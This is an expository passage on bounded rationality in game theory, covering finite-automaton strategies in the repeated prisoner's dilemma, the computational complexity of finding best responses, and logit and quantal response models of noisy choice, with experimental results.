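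The equilibria also depend on what players can observe. Suppose player 1 can stay out, for payoffs of 2 to player 1 and 0 to player 2, or trust player 2. Player 2 then either honours the trust, for payoffs of 3 and 1, or abuses it, for 1 and 3. If both choose at once and see each other's choices, some equilibria include rounds of honoured trust, because player 2 can threaten abuse by visibly choosing it while player 1 stays out.

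If player 2 moves second, player 1 cannot see that threat in rounds where player 1 stays out. In an equilibrium where player 1 trusts, player 2's only visible action would therefore be to honour the trust, which takes a one-state machine. Player 1's machine must then also have one state and trust in every round, so player 2 would do better to abuse the trust. The only equilibrium is for player 1 to stay out in every round.

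### Machines that evolve

Players might also arrive at their machines by trial and error rather than calculation. In evolutionary models, machines that earn more become more common in a population, and a machine is stable if a few newcomers of another type cannot displace it.

The economists Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson concluded in 1992 that stable machines must achieve the highest total payoff, here 3 each. In 2002, Oscar Volij concluded instead that always defect is the only stable machine. Both used size as a tie-breaker, but Volij applied it earlier. When a few tit-for-tat players enter a population of players who always defect, both types average 1 against a defector, but the newcomers average 3 against each other. Volij compared sizes as soon as the payoffs against the common type were equal, so the larger tit-for-tat machine loses. Binmore and Samuelson first compared payoffs against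 the newcomers, so tit-for-tat spreads.

Tit-for-tat does not last in their model either, since a machine that always cooperates does just as well with one state. The Showoff machine lasts because no one-state machine averages 3 against it. But it fails Volij's stricter test, because a two-state machine that defects once and then always cooperates earns the same and is no larger, so nothing prevents it from spreading.

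Ho (1996), in *Finite automata play repeated prisoner's dilemma with information processing costs*, simulated the evolution of strategies with a genetic algorithm, which copies and varies the more successful ones. The game had a known number of rounds, and the initial population mostly defected. Without a penalty, the machines came to cooperate. A penalty on machine size eliminated cooperation, but a penalty on how often a machine switches states did not.

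A likely explanation is that the second penalty does not apply to a punishment state until the machine enters it. Two tit-for-tat players who cooperate never switch states. Rubinstein's penalty applies to every state, used or not, so keeping a threat lowers a player's payoff even if the threat is never carried out. Ho's finding suggests that cooperation depends more on the kind of penalty than on whether there is one, though a simulation cannot show which kind real players face.

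### A cost compared with a cap

A cap and a cost both penalise complicated strategies, yet they have nearly opposite effects on cooperation.

| | Cap on states | Infinitely small cost of states |
|---|---|---|
| Endless play | Grim against itself is an equilibrium if each cap is at least 2 | Grim against itself is not an equilibrium |
| Known number of rounds | Cooperation becomes possible if the cap is low enough | Both players defect in every round |

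In a game repeated forever, cooperation depends on a threat that players never carry out. Players can keep this threat under a cap on the number of memory states, but if each state has a cost, they drop the states they don't use, and the threat is lost. In a game of known length, a cap can keep players from counting the rounds, as in Neyman's theorem. An infinitely small cost cannot, because a player would accept any number of extra states for one more point.

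A larger cost can deter players from counting rounds. Rubinstein's Proposition 9.1 shows this for the stopping game, where stopping alone brings 5 points instead of 3. Against an opponent who never stops, stopping in the last of T rounds earns 2 more points but takes T − 1 more states. If each state costs c points, neither player ever stopping is therefore an equilibrium when c is at least 2/(T − 1), which is 2/9 of a point with ten rounds. Below that threshold, the only equilibrium without mixing is for both to stop in round 1, which remains an equilibrium whatever the value of c. The cost therefore adds a cooperative outcome here, although it removed some in endless play.

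The stopping game avoids the problem of idle threats because players need no state for punishment. The prisoner's dilemma of known length has that problem as well as the problem of players counting rounds. A cost on memory that deters counting would also lead two tit-for-tat players to drop their second state, which they never use against each other.

The Showoff machine deals with both. In a ten-round game, two players who use it earn 1 + 9 × 3 = 28 points each. The only way to earn more against it is to cooperate in rounds 2 to 9 and defect in round 10, for 29 points. That takes nine states, seven more than Showoff, so a player gains nothing by switching if each state costs at least 1/7 of a point. Always defecting saves one state but earns only 25 points, so it is better only if each state costs more than 3 points. For any cost in between, two Showoff machines form an equilibrium with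 nine rounds of cooperation, one fewer than tit-for-tat allows under a low cap.

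## How hard it is to find the best strategy

The caps and costs discussed so far apply to the machine a player runs. Rubinstein wrote in 1986 that he did not deal with "the costs of computing optimal behavioral rules". Players also have to find a good strategy, and for that they need to know or guess how the opponent will behave. Finding a strategy can be hard even when running it is easy, just as a lock that opens in seconds with the combination may take days to open without it.

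Computer scientists judge how hard a problem is by how fast the number of steps needed to solve it grows with its size. A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size, such as its square. For a problem of size n = 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000, and one that takes 2^n steps needs about 10^30.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time, however long it takes to find one. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time method exists for NP-hard problems.

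### Tracing the opponent's machine

Suppose the opponent plays tit-for-two-tats, which defects only if the player defected in both of the last two rounds. The machine that plays this strategy has three states. In each state, the player's action determines the player's payoff and the machine's next state.

| State | Opponent's action | If the player cooperates | If the player defects |
|---|---|---|---|
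| Calm | C | earns 3, then Calm | earns 4, then Warned |
| Warned | C | earns 3, then Calm | earns 4, then Punishing |
| Punishing | D | earns 0, then Calm | earns 1, then Punishing |

This is a graph with three points and six arrows, and any plan against the opponent is a walk along the arrows. In endless play, only the loops affect the average payoff. Mor, Goldman and Rosenschein (1996) point out in *Learn Your Opponent's Strategy (in Polynomial Time)!* that the player needs to consider only loops that pass through each point at most once. Any other loop consists of several of these, so its average payoff cannot be higher than that of the best of them.

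| Loop | Player's actions | Payoffs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | C | 3 | 3 |
| Calm, Warned | D, C | 4, 3 | 3½ |
| Calm, Warned, Punishing | D, D, C | 4, 4, 0 | 2⅔ |
| Punishing | D | 1 | 1 |

The best response is to alternate between defecting and cooperating, which takes two states.

Listing loops is slow for a large machine, because the number of loops can grow exponentially with the number of states. In a game of known length, working backwards is quicker. This is done by calculating the most the player can still earn from each state with one round left, then with two, and so on.

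| Rounds left | Calm | Warned | Punishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| 3 | 11 | 11 | 8 |
| 4 | 15 | 14 | 11 |

With two rounds left in the Calm state, for example, cooperating earns 3 now and 4 in the last round, while defecting earns 4 in both, so the entry is 8. Each row takes six additions. Continuing the table to ten rounds gives a best total of 36 points, compared with 30 for steady cooperation. For an opponent with a thousand states and a game of a thousand rounds, the calculation takes two million additions, which is trivial for a computer. Itzhak Gilboa's *The complexity of computing best-response automata in repeated games* (1988) showed that finding a best-response machine takes polynomial time when the number of players is fixed.

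The graph also works if the opponent chooses at random. Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability 0.9 after the player cooperates and 0.3 after the player defects. Defecting gains the player one point immediately but lowers the probability that the opponent cooperates in the next round by 0.6. The opponent's cooperation is worth 3 points, so the player loses 1.8 points on average in the next round, and the best strategy is to always cooperate. If the two probabilities differed by less than a third, the best strategy would be to always defect.

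In *Pure Strategy Best Responses to Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games*, Wang and Lin (2019) proved that a player has a best response that never randomises when opponents remember the last k rounds and always give each action some chance. To find it, they treat each possible record of k rounds as a point on the graph. The graph grows quickly with memory, from 64 points for three rounds to about a million for ten.

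### Several opponents, or one unknown opponent

Suppose the opponent is equally likely to be playing tit-for-tat or tit-for-two-tats. The player can find out which by defecting in round 1 and cooperating in round 2, because only tit-for-tat will defect in round 2. Both machines are back in their starting state by round 3. From then on, the player cooperates against tit-for-tat and alternates between defecting and cooperating against tit-for-two-tats, for an expected average payoff of 3¼.

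If the alternatives are grim and tit-for-two-tats, the same test is a mistake. Grim defects forever after a single defection, so a player who tests averages 1 against grim and 3½ against tit-for-two-tats, for an expected 2¼. Always cooperating would have earned 3.

To plan such a test, the player must track which state each possible machine would be in. Tit-for-tat and tit-for-two-tats have two and three states, so there are at most six combinations. Ten possible machines with ten states each have up to ten billion. Ben-Porath (1990), in *The complexity of computing a best response automaton in repeated games*, found that this growth is a real obstacle. When the player is uncertain about the opponent's machine, finding a best response is not a polynomial problem, and neither is checking whether a given machine is a best response. Both become polynomial if the number of machines the opponent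 might be using is known in advance.

The number of states multiplies in the same way when a player faces several opponents at once, because the state of the game then combines all their states. Gilboa concludes that the problem is "difficult" if the number of players is not fixed.

### A limit on one's own states

A best response never needs more states than the opponent's machine has, but a player's limit may be lower than that. According to Mor and colleagues, Papadimitriou showed in 1992 that designing the best machine becomes harder as the limit on its states becomes tighter.

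A cap on the size of the player's machine makes the best strategy harder to find, even though it leaves fewer machines to choose from. Without a cap, the player can decide what to do in each of the opponent's states separately, as in the tables above. With a cap, the player has to use one state of its machine for several of the opponent's states. The right action in one of them then depends on which others share its state, so the player cannot make the choices one at a time.

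With two actions, about 3.6 × 10^16 strategies need ten states or fewer, and a computer testing a billion per second would take more than a year to try them all. Lowering the cap to two states makes the search easy, because only 26 strategies are left to compare. The hard cases are the intermediate caps, which are low enough to rule out the easy method but still leave too many strategies to test.

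So a cap makes a strategy simpler to run but can make it harder to choose. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis's theorem on cooperation under a cap covers only what players do after they have chosen their strategies.

### Opponents who have to be unlocked

In these cases the player knows the opponent's machine, or at least the list it comes from. Fortnow and Whang's *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players* (1994) examines what a player can achieve by learning about the opponent during the game. It uses the same payoffs as here.

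One of their machines works like a combination lock. It defects until the player has played a particular string of actions, such as C, D, C, C, D. It then cooperates for as long as the player defects, which earns the player 4 per round. If the player cooperates, the lock closes again.

A lock with a string of 20 actions needs only 21 states. A player who knows the string opens it in 20 rounds. Fortnow and Whang show that whatever method a player who doesn't know it uses, some string will not come up in the first 2^20 (about a million) rounds. A player can get close to this limit by playing a de Bruijn sequence, which contains every string of 20 actions.

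In matching pennies, by contrast, they found a polynomial-time strategy that learns to beat any finite machine within a polynomial number of rounds. Whichever side of the coin the opponent shows, the player can win that round by showing the right side, so the opponent cannot reward or punish the player's earlier moves.

Learning is also limited because a player cannot tell grim from always cooperate without defecting. A single defection makes grim defect forever, but never defecting against always cooperate gives up a point in every round, so no single strategy is best against both. Fortnow and Whang call strategies like grim "vengeful" and allow the player a grace period, in which early mistakes do not count because a strategy is compared only with others that begin the same way. By that standard, one computable strategy eventually does as well as possible against every finite machine, but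 it may take exponentially many rounds.

Mor and colleagues looked for opponents who are easier to learn. Their simple machines are the smallest that can enforce a given pair of average payoffs, with the fewest changes between types of state. There are fewer than 24Q³ simple machines with Q states, which is fewer than 24,000 for ten states, so a player can check them all in polynomial time. This helps only if the opponent has chosen a simple machine, and an opponent who wants to be hard to learn has no reason to choose one.

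### When players write programs

No finite machine can follow the simple rule of defecting whenever the other player has defected more often than cooperated, because it would have to keep a count that can grow without limit. Chen, Tang and Wang (2017), in *Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines*, therefore let the players use programs that must run in polynomial time or with limited memory.

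An opponent's program can be quick to run even when the best response to it is hard to find. For example, a program might use three statements about x, y and z: "x or y is true", "x is false or z is true", and "y or z is false". It treats the player's first three actions as values for x, y and z, with C for true and D for false. From then on, it cooperates if these values make all three statements true and defects otherwise.

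Two of the eight possible strings work here: C, D, C and D, C, D. With 100 variables there would be about 10^30 strings, but the program would still have to check only the one it receives, which takes a moment. Finding a string that works is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem. Chen and colleagues conclude that it is NP-complete to decide whether a player can reach a given total against an opponent whose program runs in polynomial time. Unlike the player facing a lock, this player can read the whole program and still not know which moves to play.

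If the opponent's program has limited memory, finding the best strategy against it is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and includes all of NP. This does not contradict Gilboa's result, because he measures the work against the number of states. A program with 40 bits of memory has a short description but about a trillion states.

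Limits on programs can also create new equilibria. Some strategies would do badly against an opponent with unlimited computing power but well against one known to be limited. Chen and colleagues show that some of these become equilibrium strategies when play never ends.

Megiddo and Wigderson's 1986 result on cooperation between programs of limited size depends on an unproved hypothesis. Lacote showed in 2005 that players in games of known length can sustain cooperation if and only if the length of the shortest program for one player's strategy is substantially smaller than the number of rounds.

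### Opponents with no computable best response

In a game of known length, a program with unlimited computation can always find a best response to another program by trying every sequence of actions, but this is impossible when play never ends. Dargaj and Simonsen (2020), in *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies*, credit Vicki Knoblauch with proving in 1994 that in the endless prisoner's dilemma there is a program that has a best response, but no program can play one.

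In a simplified version of the argument, all possible computer programs are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. For each n, the opponent uses round 2^n to ask whether program n, given its own number as input, will stop with the output 0 or with some other output. The player answers C for 0 and D for any other output. If the program never stops, either answer is accepted.

Between questions, the opponent runs each program it has asked about a little further. If one of them stops and the player's answer about it was wrong, the opponent defects forever. Otherwise it keeps cooperating.

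A player who answered every question correctly could defect in all the other rounds and average 4, since the questions become rarer and rarer. But no program can answer every question correctly. For any program that plays the game, there is another program, numbered q, that simulates the match up to question q and then outputs whatever makes the player's answer wrong. The opponent eventually discovers the mistake, and the player's long-run average falls to 1 or less.

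This mistake may come extremely late, because question q comes in round 2^q and q could have hundreds of digits. We can therefore learn little from the result about games short enough for people to play.

Fortnow and Whang proved a stronger version, in which the opponent runs in polynomial time. Whatever program plays against it, and however long its initial grace period, some strategy that plays the same way during that period earns more. The difference is at least one point per round or arbitrarily close to it.

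Dargaj and Simonsen showed that, for players who care about long-run averages, a two-player game has this property if and only if a player's best possible payoff in one round depends on what the opponent does. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best payoff is 4 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. In matching pennies it is 1 either way, so a program can always respond optimally by working out the opponent's next coin and showing the right one.

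Nachbar and Zame (1996), in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, proved the result for players who give later rounds less weight, in a large class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma. But a program can then get arbitrarily close to the best payoff, because rounds far in the future count for almost nothing.

### Programs that read each other

Rubinstein also applies the theory of computation to single-round games. Each player submits a program, which receives the text of the other's program and then chooses an action. If a program never stops, its owner plays a fixed default action.

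In the prisoner's dilemma, a program can make the best response to every program it might meet, because defecting is always best. In the following game, adapted from Rubinstein's book, no program can do this for player 1, who chooses the row. The default actions are Middle for player 1 and Right for player 2.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 0, 2 | 2, 0 |
| **Middle** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

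Player 1 should play Up against Left and Down against Right. Player 2 can submit a program that computes what player 1's program will do against it, then plays Right against Up and Left against Down, so player 1 is wrong in both cases. If player 1's program never stops, player 1 plays Middle, which is not the best response to anything.

Whether a player has a program that always responds optimally to the other player's program depends on the default actions, which are the actions players take if their programs never halt. If the default actions form an equilibrium, each player has such a program. It simulates the other program and picks the best reply, and if the simulation never ends, both players take their equilibrium actions. Rubinstein doubts that impossibility results about such programs make the case for bounded rationality. He thinks the interesting difficulties come from more ordinary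 limits on time, machine size and the ability to calculate.

His other argument concerns cooperation. Suppose a program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, each gets 3. If one player submits a different program, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. So it is an equilibrium for both to submit the original program, even though the game lasts one round and defecting is better against either move.

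The program can store a set of instructions as text and then carry out those same instructions, which check whether the other program consists of the stored text followed by the instructions themselves. It cannot contain a copy of its whole text, because that copy would need to contain another copy, and so on.

Rubinstein contrasts the rule "I play C if and only if my opponent is like me" with "I play C if and only if my opponent plays C". The first settles what happens when both players follow it, and the second does not. However, the equilibrium is brittle, because two programs that do exactly the same thing but differ by one character would defect against each other. The equilibrium also requires each player to see the other's complete program, which Rubinstein calls a very strong assumption.

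### Charging for the calculation

*Game Theory with Costly Computation*, a 2008 paper by Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass, includes computation in the game itself. Players choose programs, and a player's payoff depends on both the actions and the complexity of the program, such as its running time or memory use. The complexity of searching for a good move therefore counts against the player's payoff, just as a machine's states do in Rubinstein's model.

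A game whose payoffs depend on how much computation the players use may have no equilibrium. Halpern and Pass show this with rock-paper-scissors, and the same reasoning works for matching pennies. Suppose that a program that tosses a coin has 0.1 deducted from its payoff, while one that always shows the same side has nothing deducted. Against any given opponent, one of the two sides wins at least as often as tossing does, because tossing only averages the two. Always showing that side also avoids the deduction, so neither player tosses in equilibrium. But if neither tosses, the loser would do better by switching sides.

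A mixed-strategy equilibrium normally exists because players can randomise without penalty. If they could pick at random between the two fixed-coin programs without penalty, they would choose each with probability one half, and the game would again have an equilibrium.

Even when equilibria exist, they may be hard to find. In an endlessly repeated game with two players, the folk theorem shows how to construct one by choosing a cycle of outcomes and punishing any departure from it. Mor and colleagues give a polynomial-time method for building machines that do this in the prisoner's dilemma, with half of the states for the cycle and half for the punishment. This approach is less useful with three players, because it is hard to work out how severely two of them can punish the third. Christian Borgs, Jennifer Chayes and colleagues proved in *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2008) that finding any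 equilibrium of an endless three-player game is, in general, as hard as finding one in a two-player game played once, a problem that most computer scientists believe has no polynomial-time method.

### Who chooses the machine?

In a 1998 review of Rubinstein's book, the economist Daniel Friedman noted that models of limited players tend to be more complicated than the standard models they replace, so it is unclear how people with such limited abilities could cope with them. In a machine game, for example, the player has to weigh payoffs against the size of the machine, which is harder than maximizing payoffs alone.

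Nachbar and Zame note that every finite machine has a best response that is also a finite machine, but there may be no finite machine that can find it. A general computer can find it. But if the players are general computers themselves, some strategies have no computable best response.

Rubinstein accepts that his players face no limit when they choose a machine. He does not find this peculiar, because people often make complicated calculations about how to instruct someone with limited abilities, including their own future selves. An employer, for example, can take months to design a routine that an employee carries out on a busy day. This defence is convincing where the chooser and the machine are different, or where one careful choice covers many later occasions. It does not apply to a person who has to work out a strategy during the game.

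A player may also keep playing a certain way out of habit and change only for a substantial gain, because changing takes time, retraining and some emotional effort. Rubinstein mentions this as a motive for Radner's idea that players ignore gains below some amount ε. Such a player changes machines less often. But in Radner's model the player still calculates the gain from each change and compares it with ε, so the calculation is as hard as before.

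Friedman preferred to assume that routines come from learning or evolution. In Ho's simulation, for example, cooperation spread even though no player compared machines. The survey *Computer Science and Game Theory* likewise says that people clearly do not find best responses by extensive computation, and suggests that finite machines can often represent their rules of thumb.

Evolution does not need a clever chooser, but it still has to search for a good strategy. It could easily find the reply to tit-for-two-tats, which has two states and earns more on average than steady cooperation from the second round on. It would have much more trouble opening the 20-action lock, because a newcomer with half of the string right earns no more than one with none of it right. Selection therefore does not favour partial progress, and the population has to hit on the whole string by chance.

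## Choice with random error

A limit on memory never makes a player misjudge which of two payoffs is larger. Another family of models doesn't limit memory but lets players choose the worse option by mistake, more often when the payoffs differ little. The idea comes from psychology experiments in which people judged which of two lights was brighter or which of two sounds was louder. They seldom erred when the difference was large, and they came close to guessing when it was very small.

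### Luce's rule

In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed a formula for choices with random error. Each option has a positive number, and a person chooses the option with probability equal to that number's share of the total. If two options have the numbers 3 and 1, the person chooses them 75% and 25% of the time. Luce derived the rule from the axiom that the ratio between the probabilities of two options does not depend on what else is available.

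The economist Gérard Debreu objected to the axiom in 1960. In the version of his objection that became standard, a traveller takes the train and a red bus equally often. Then a blue bus starts running that is identical to the red one except for its colour. The rule gives each of the three a probability of one third, so the probability of going by bus rises from one half to two thirds only because the second bus is a different colour.

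Rubinstein applies Luce's rule to games by using expected payoffs as the values of the actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, if the other player cooperates with probability p, the expected payoff is 3p from cooperating and 3p + 1 from defecting. When both players follow the rule, p must equal 3p/(6p + 1), so either both always defect or both cooperate a third of the time.

Unlike in ordinary game theory, adding the same amount to every payoff changes the solution. With one extra point in every cell, the only solution is to cooperate 41% of the time, and with ten extra points it is 48%. The rule also breaks down when payoffs are negative. Rubinstein uses it only to show that equilibrium analysis works with other theories of choice, and he doubts its appeal as a description of how anyone decides.

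### Logit choice

Economists mostly use a variant that avoids both problems. In logit choice, a player picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of λ times its expected payoff. With two actions that pay π1 and π2,

probability of action 1 = e^(λπ1) / (e^(λπ1) + e^(λπ2)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(π1 − π2))).

Only the difference between the payoffs matters, so adding a constant to both does not change the choice probabilities. When the precision λ is 0, the player chooses at random, and as λ grows the choice approaches a best response.

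In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting gives a payoff 1 higher than cooperating, whatever the other player does. The chance of cooperating is therefore 1/(1 + e^λ).

| Precision λ | Chance of cooperating | Average payoff to each player |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2 |
| 0.5 | 38% | 1.76 |
| 1 | 27% | 1.54 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.24 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 1.01 |

The players do better the more mistakes they make, because each act of cooperation takes 1 point from the cooperator and gives the other player 3.

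One way to derive the formula is to suppose that a player sees each payoff with a random error and picks the action that looks best. If the errors are independent draws from an extreme value distribution, the choice probabilities are exactly logit. Normally distributed errors give a similar curve, called probit. The error can be a mistake, or it can represent something the payoffs leave out, such as a player's altruism or dislike of risk.

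Multiplying every payoff by ten has the same effect as multiplying λ by ten, so logit players should make far fewer mistakes when the stakes are high. But in an experiment by Susan Laury and Charles Holt, with payoffs from a few dollars to several hundred, choices varied about as much at high stakes as at low ones. A version of Luce's rule that raises payoffs to a power fitted those choices better than logit, because multiplying all the payoffs by the same number does not change its probabilities.

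### Equilibrium among players who make mistakes

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, built a theory of games on noisy choice. In a quantal response equilibrium, every player makes noisy choices and correctly anticipates the others' choice probabilities. These probabilities determine the expected payoffs, which in turn must produce the same probabilities. The equilibrium is therefore a fixed point, meaning a point that a calculation maps back to itself. Nash equilibrium is also a fixed point, with best responses in place of noisy ones.

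The prisoner's dilemma hides this circularity, because the advantage of defecting does not depend on the other player. It shows in a coordination game. Suppose two players each choose A or B, and get 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. When the other chooses A with probability p, A pays 2p and B pays 1 − p. With logit choice and both players alike, the equilibrium condition is

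p = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(3p − 1))).

The right-hand side is always strictly between 0 and 1, so it is larger than p at p = 0 and smaller than p at p = 1. Since it changes continuously, it must equal p somewhere in between, so an equilibrium exists. An equilibrium also exists for any number of players and actions because, by Brouwer's theorem, a continuous map from the set of possible choice probabilities into itself has a fixed point.

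The condition may have several solutions. At λ = 1 it has one, in which each player chooses A 80% of the time, and at λ = 2 that rises to 98%. Two more solutions appear once λ passes about 3.1, and at λ = 4 the probabilities of choosing A in the three solutions are roughly 2%, 24% and 100%. As λ grows further, these probabilities approach 0, 1/3 and 1, their values in the three Nash equilibria in which both players use the same strategy.

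McKelvey and Palfrey proved that logit equilibria always approach Nash equilibria as the error vanishes. They also showed that, in almost all games, the logit model selects one Nash equilibrium. To find it, one starts with random play at λ = 0 and follows the equilibrium as λ rises. Here that path leads to both players choosing A. The folk theorem and the caps on memory left many equilibria, so a model that selects one is attractive, although the selection depends on the logit form of the errors.

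### Two experiments

In a Nash equilibrium of matching pennies, each player randomises to keep the other indifferent. A player's own payoffs therefore do not affect that player's behaviour, which is hard to believe of real people. Goeree and Holt tested this in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (2001) with 50 economics students at the University of Virginia, who played each version of the game once, for money.

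The row player chose Top or Bottom and the column player Left or Right. In the basic version, the row player earned 80 cents at Top-Left and Bottom-Right and 40 cents otherwise, and the column player earned the reverse. Goeree and Holt then changed only the row player's payoff at Top-Left. The logit figures below come from solving the equilibrium with λ = 0.05 and payoffs in cents.

| Row player's payoff at Top-Left | Top: observed | Top: Nash | Top: logit | Left: observed | Left: Nash | Left: logit |
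|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 48% | 50% | 50% | 48% | 50% | 50% |
| 320 | 96% | 50% | 82% | 16% | 13% | 22% |
| 44 | 8% | 50% | 36% | 80% | 91% | 64% |

Row players favored the large payoff and avoided the small one. Nash equilibrium predicts neither tendency, and logit equilibrium predicts both but understates them. If both players have the same λ, logit equilibrium cannot put the probability of Top above about 85% in the second game. Nash equilibrium fits the column players' choices slightly better than logit equilibrium does. Each role had 25 people, so one person's choice changes a percentage by 4 points.

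In the second experiment, the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a whole number from 180 to 300. Both receive the lower number, and the player who named the higher one also pays R to the other. If R is above 1, a player does best by naming one less than the other player, unless the other names 180, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to name 180. The same number of students played once with R = 180 and once with R = 5, with other games in between.

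With R = 180, nearly 80% of subjects named 180, and the average was 201. With R = 5, about the same share named 300, and the average was 280. Standard theory does not explain the difference.

Noise explains it because the loss from naming too high a number depends on the penalty R. If the other player names 290, someone who names 300 gets 285 when R = 5, only 9 less than the best possible. When R = 180, the same choice earns 359 less than the best possible. Against an opponent who picks entirely at random, the best number to name is 290 or 291 in the low-penalty game and 180 in the high-penalty game. A little error therefore raises the numbers named in the low-penalty game, and each player's response to the other's error raises them further.

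Practice did not remove the effect. In an earlier version with numbers from 80 to 200, students played repeatedly with changing partners. With a penalty of R = 5, the average rose from about 180 to 196 in the first five rounds. Groups with penalties of 5, 10, 20, 25, 50 and 80 ended with averages of 195, 186, 119, 138, 85 and 81, respectively. The distribution of numbers in the last five rounds was close to a logit equilibrium.

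### Can the model fit anything?

In many papers, researchers judged quantal response equilibrium by how closely it matched the data once they had chosen the best-fitting errors. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, showed that a close fit can be uninformative, because if a researcher may choose any errors that average zero, some choice will reproduce any behaviour in any one game exactly.

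Suppose 90% of players cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma where defecting pays one point more. No logit model can explain this, but a model with different errors can. Let the error on defecting always be 0, and let the error on cooperating be +2 with probability 90% and −18 with probability 10%, so that it averages zero. Cooperating then looks one point better 90% of the time, so 90% of players cooperate. The theorem still holds if the errors on different actions must be independent, as they are here, or if they must all have the same distribution but may depend on one another.

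Goeree, Holt and Thomas Palfrey accepted the theorem and restricted the errors. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, ask that choice probabilities have four properties:

- Every action has some chance of being played.
- Probabilities change smoothly with expected payoffs.
- If one action's expected payoff rises and the others stay the same, players choose it more often.
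- Players choose an action with a higher expected payoff more often than one with a lower payoff.

Independent errors with the same distribution guarantee all four properties if they can take any size, and nearly every application assumes such errors. The example with +2 and −18 violates the last property, and less contrived errors can too. Suppose three options pay 1, 2 and 3, and the player's error has a variance of 10 for the first option and 0.01 for the other two. The player then picks the worst option about a quarter of the time and the middle one almost never.

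How much these properties rule out depends on the game. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) concede in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* that in the prisoner's dilemma these properties exclude only cooperation rates of one half or more. A finding that, say, a fifth of people cooperate is therefore only a weak test of these properties.

Matching pennies is a harder test. When the row player earns 320 at Top-Left, the properties require row players to choose Top at least half the time and column players to choose Left between 12.5% and 50% of the time. Those outcomes make up 19% of all possible pairs of frequencies, or 20% in the version with 44 cents. Both of Goeree and Holt's results fall inside the permitted area. The 2005 paper also proves that, with any errors of this kind, raising the row player's payoff at Top-Left must make Top more common and Left less common, as it did in Goeree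 and Holt's results.

If each role has its own precision, quantal response equilibrium can fit any outcome inside the area. Fitting the 320-cent game takes a precision of 0.28 for row players and 0.045 for column players, and the 44-cent game takes 0.51 and 0.041. Column players look about equally precise in both games, while row players look six to twelve times as precise, and their precision changes between games. Perhaps the row players had wrong beliefs about the column players, which quantal response equilibrium rules out. The economist Evan Friedman (2019) finds that people in different roles of the same game have different biases in their beliefs, and attributes this to more sophisticated thinking by the player with the more asymmetric payoffs.

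Haile and colleagues recommend testing the model across several games while holding the errors fixed. Such tests have had mixed results. A single set of errors accounted for the effect of the penalty in the traveller's dilemma. But Goeree, Holt and Palfrey formally tested the assumption of fixed errors in an auction experiment and rejected it, and another team reported that fixed errors did badly across the games it studied. Studies that estimate λ separately for each treatment find that the best value changes as players gain experience.

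The 2018 primer gives a more encouraging example, in which logit equilibrium with λ = 0.4 roughly matches behavior in two games. In a prisoner's dilemma that Russell Cooper and colleagues ran with changing partners, it implies 22% cooperation, and they observed 20 to 25% in the later rounds. In a game where two players each want the other to give way, it implies that people give way 39% of the time. The observed rate was 37%, compared with 25% in the symmetric Nash equilibrium. Goeree and colleagues warn that there is no general reason to expect λ to be the same across experiments.

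Adding risk aversion to a model with random error can also improve its fit. In *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2002), a model with both fits a range of these games very well. The estimates of risk aversion are similar across the games and close to those from auctions and lottery choices. This is better evidence for the model than a good fit in one game, since the estimates could have differed from game to game.

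### Mistakes as a way of saving effort

Logit choice can also follow from a limit on a player's resources. In *Probabilistic choice and procedurally bounded rationality*, Mattsson and Weibull (2002) suppose that a player knows which action is best but must make an effort to carry it out. Without effort, the player picks an action at random. The player subtracts the disutility of effort from the payoff.

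If the cost is proportional to the fall in entropy, the unpredictability of the player's choice, the result is exactly logit. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates with probability p then pays

c × (ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)),

which is zero for a coin toss and rises as the choice becomes more certain. The best p satisfies p/(1 − p) = e^(−1/c). That is the logit formula with λ = 1/c. The table takes c = 1.

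| Chance of cooperating | Gain over a coin toss | Cost of control | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 27% | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 10% | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.69 | −0.19 |

The player cooperates 27% of the time because getting any closer to certain defection costs more than it earns.

The difficulty may instead lie in finding out the options' payoffs. The economist Christopher Sims introduced this approach, known as rational inattention, and Matějka and McKay's *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015) applies it to a choice from a list. Before choosing, a person can learn anything about the payoffs. The model then subtracts from their payoff an amount proportional to the expected fall in the entropy of their beliefs, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions the learning would take.

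Their result is a logit formula with weights. The person chooses option i, which pays v_i, with probability

w_i e^(v_i/c) / (w_1 e^(v_1/c) + w_2 e^(v_2/c) + …),

where c is the price of information and the weight w_i is how often the person picks that option overall. The weights depend on what the person believed at the start. If all the options looked alike beforehand, the weights are equal and plain logit remains.

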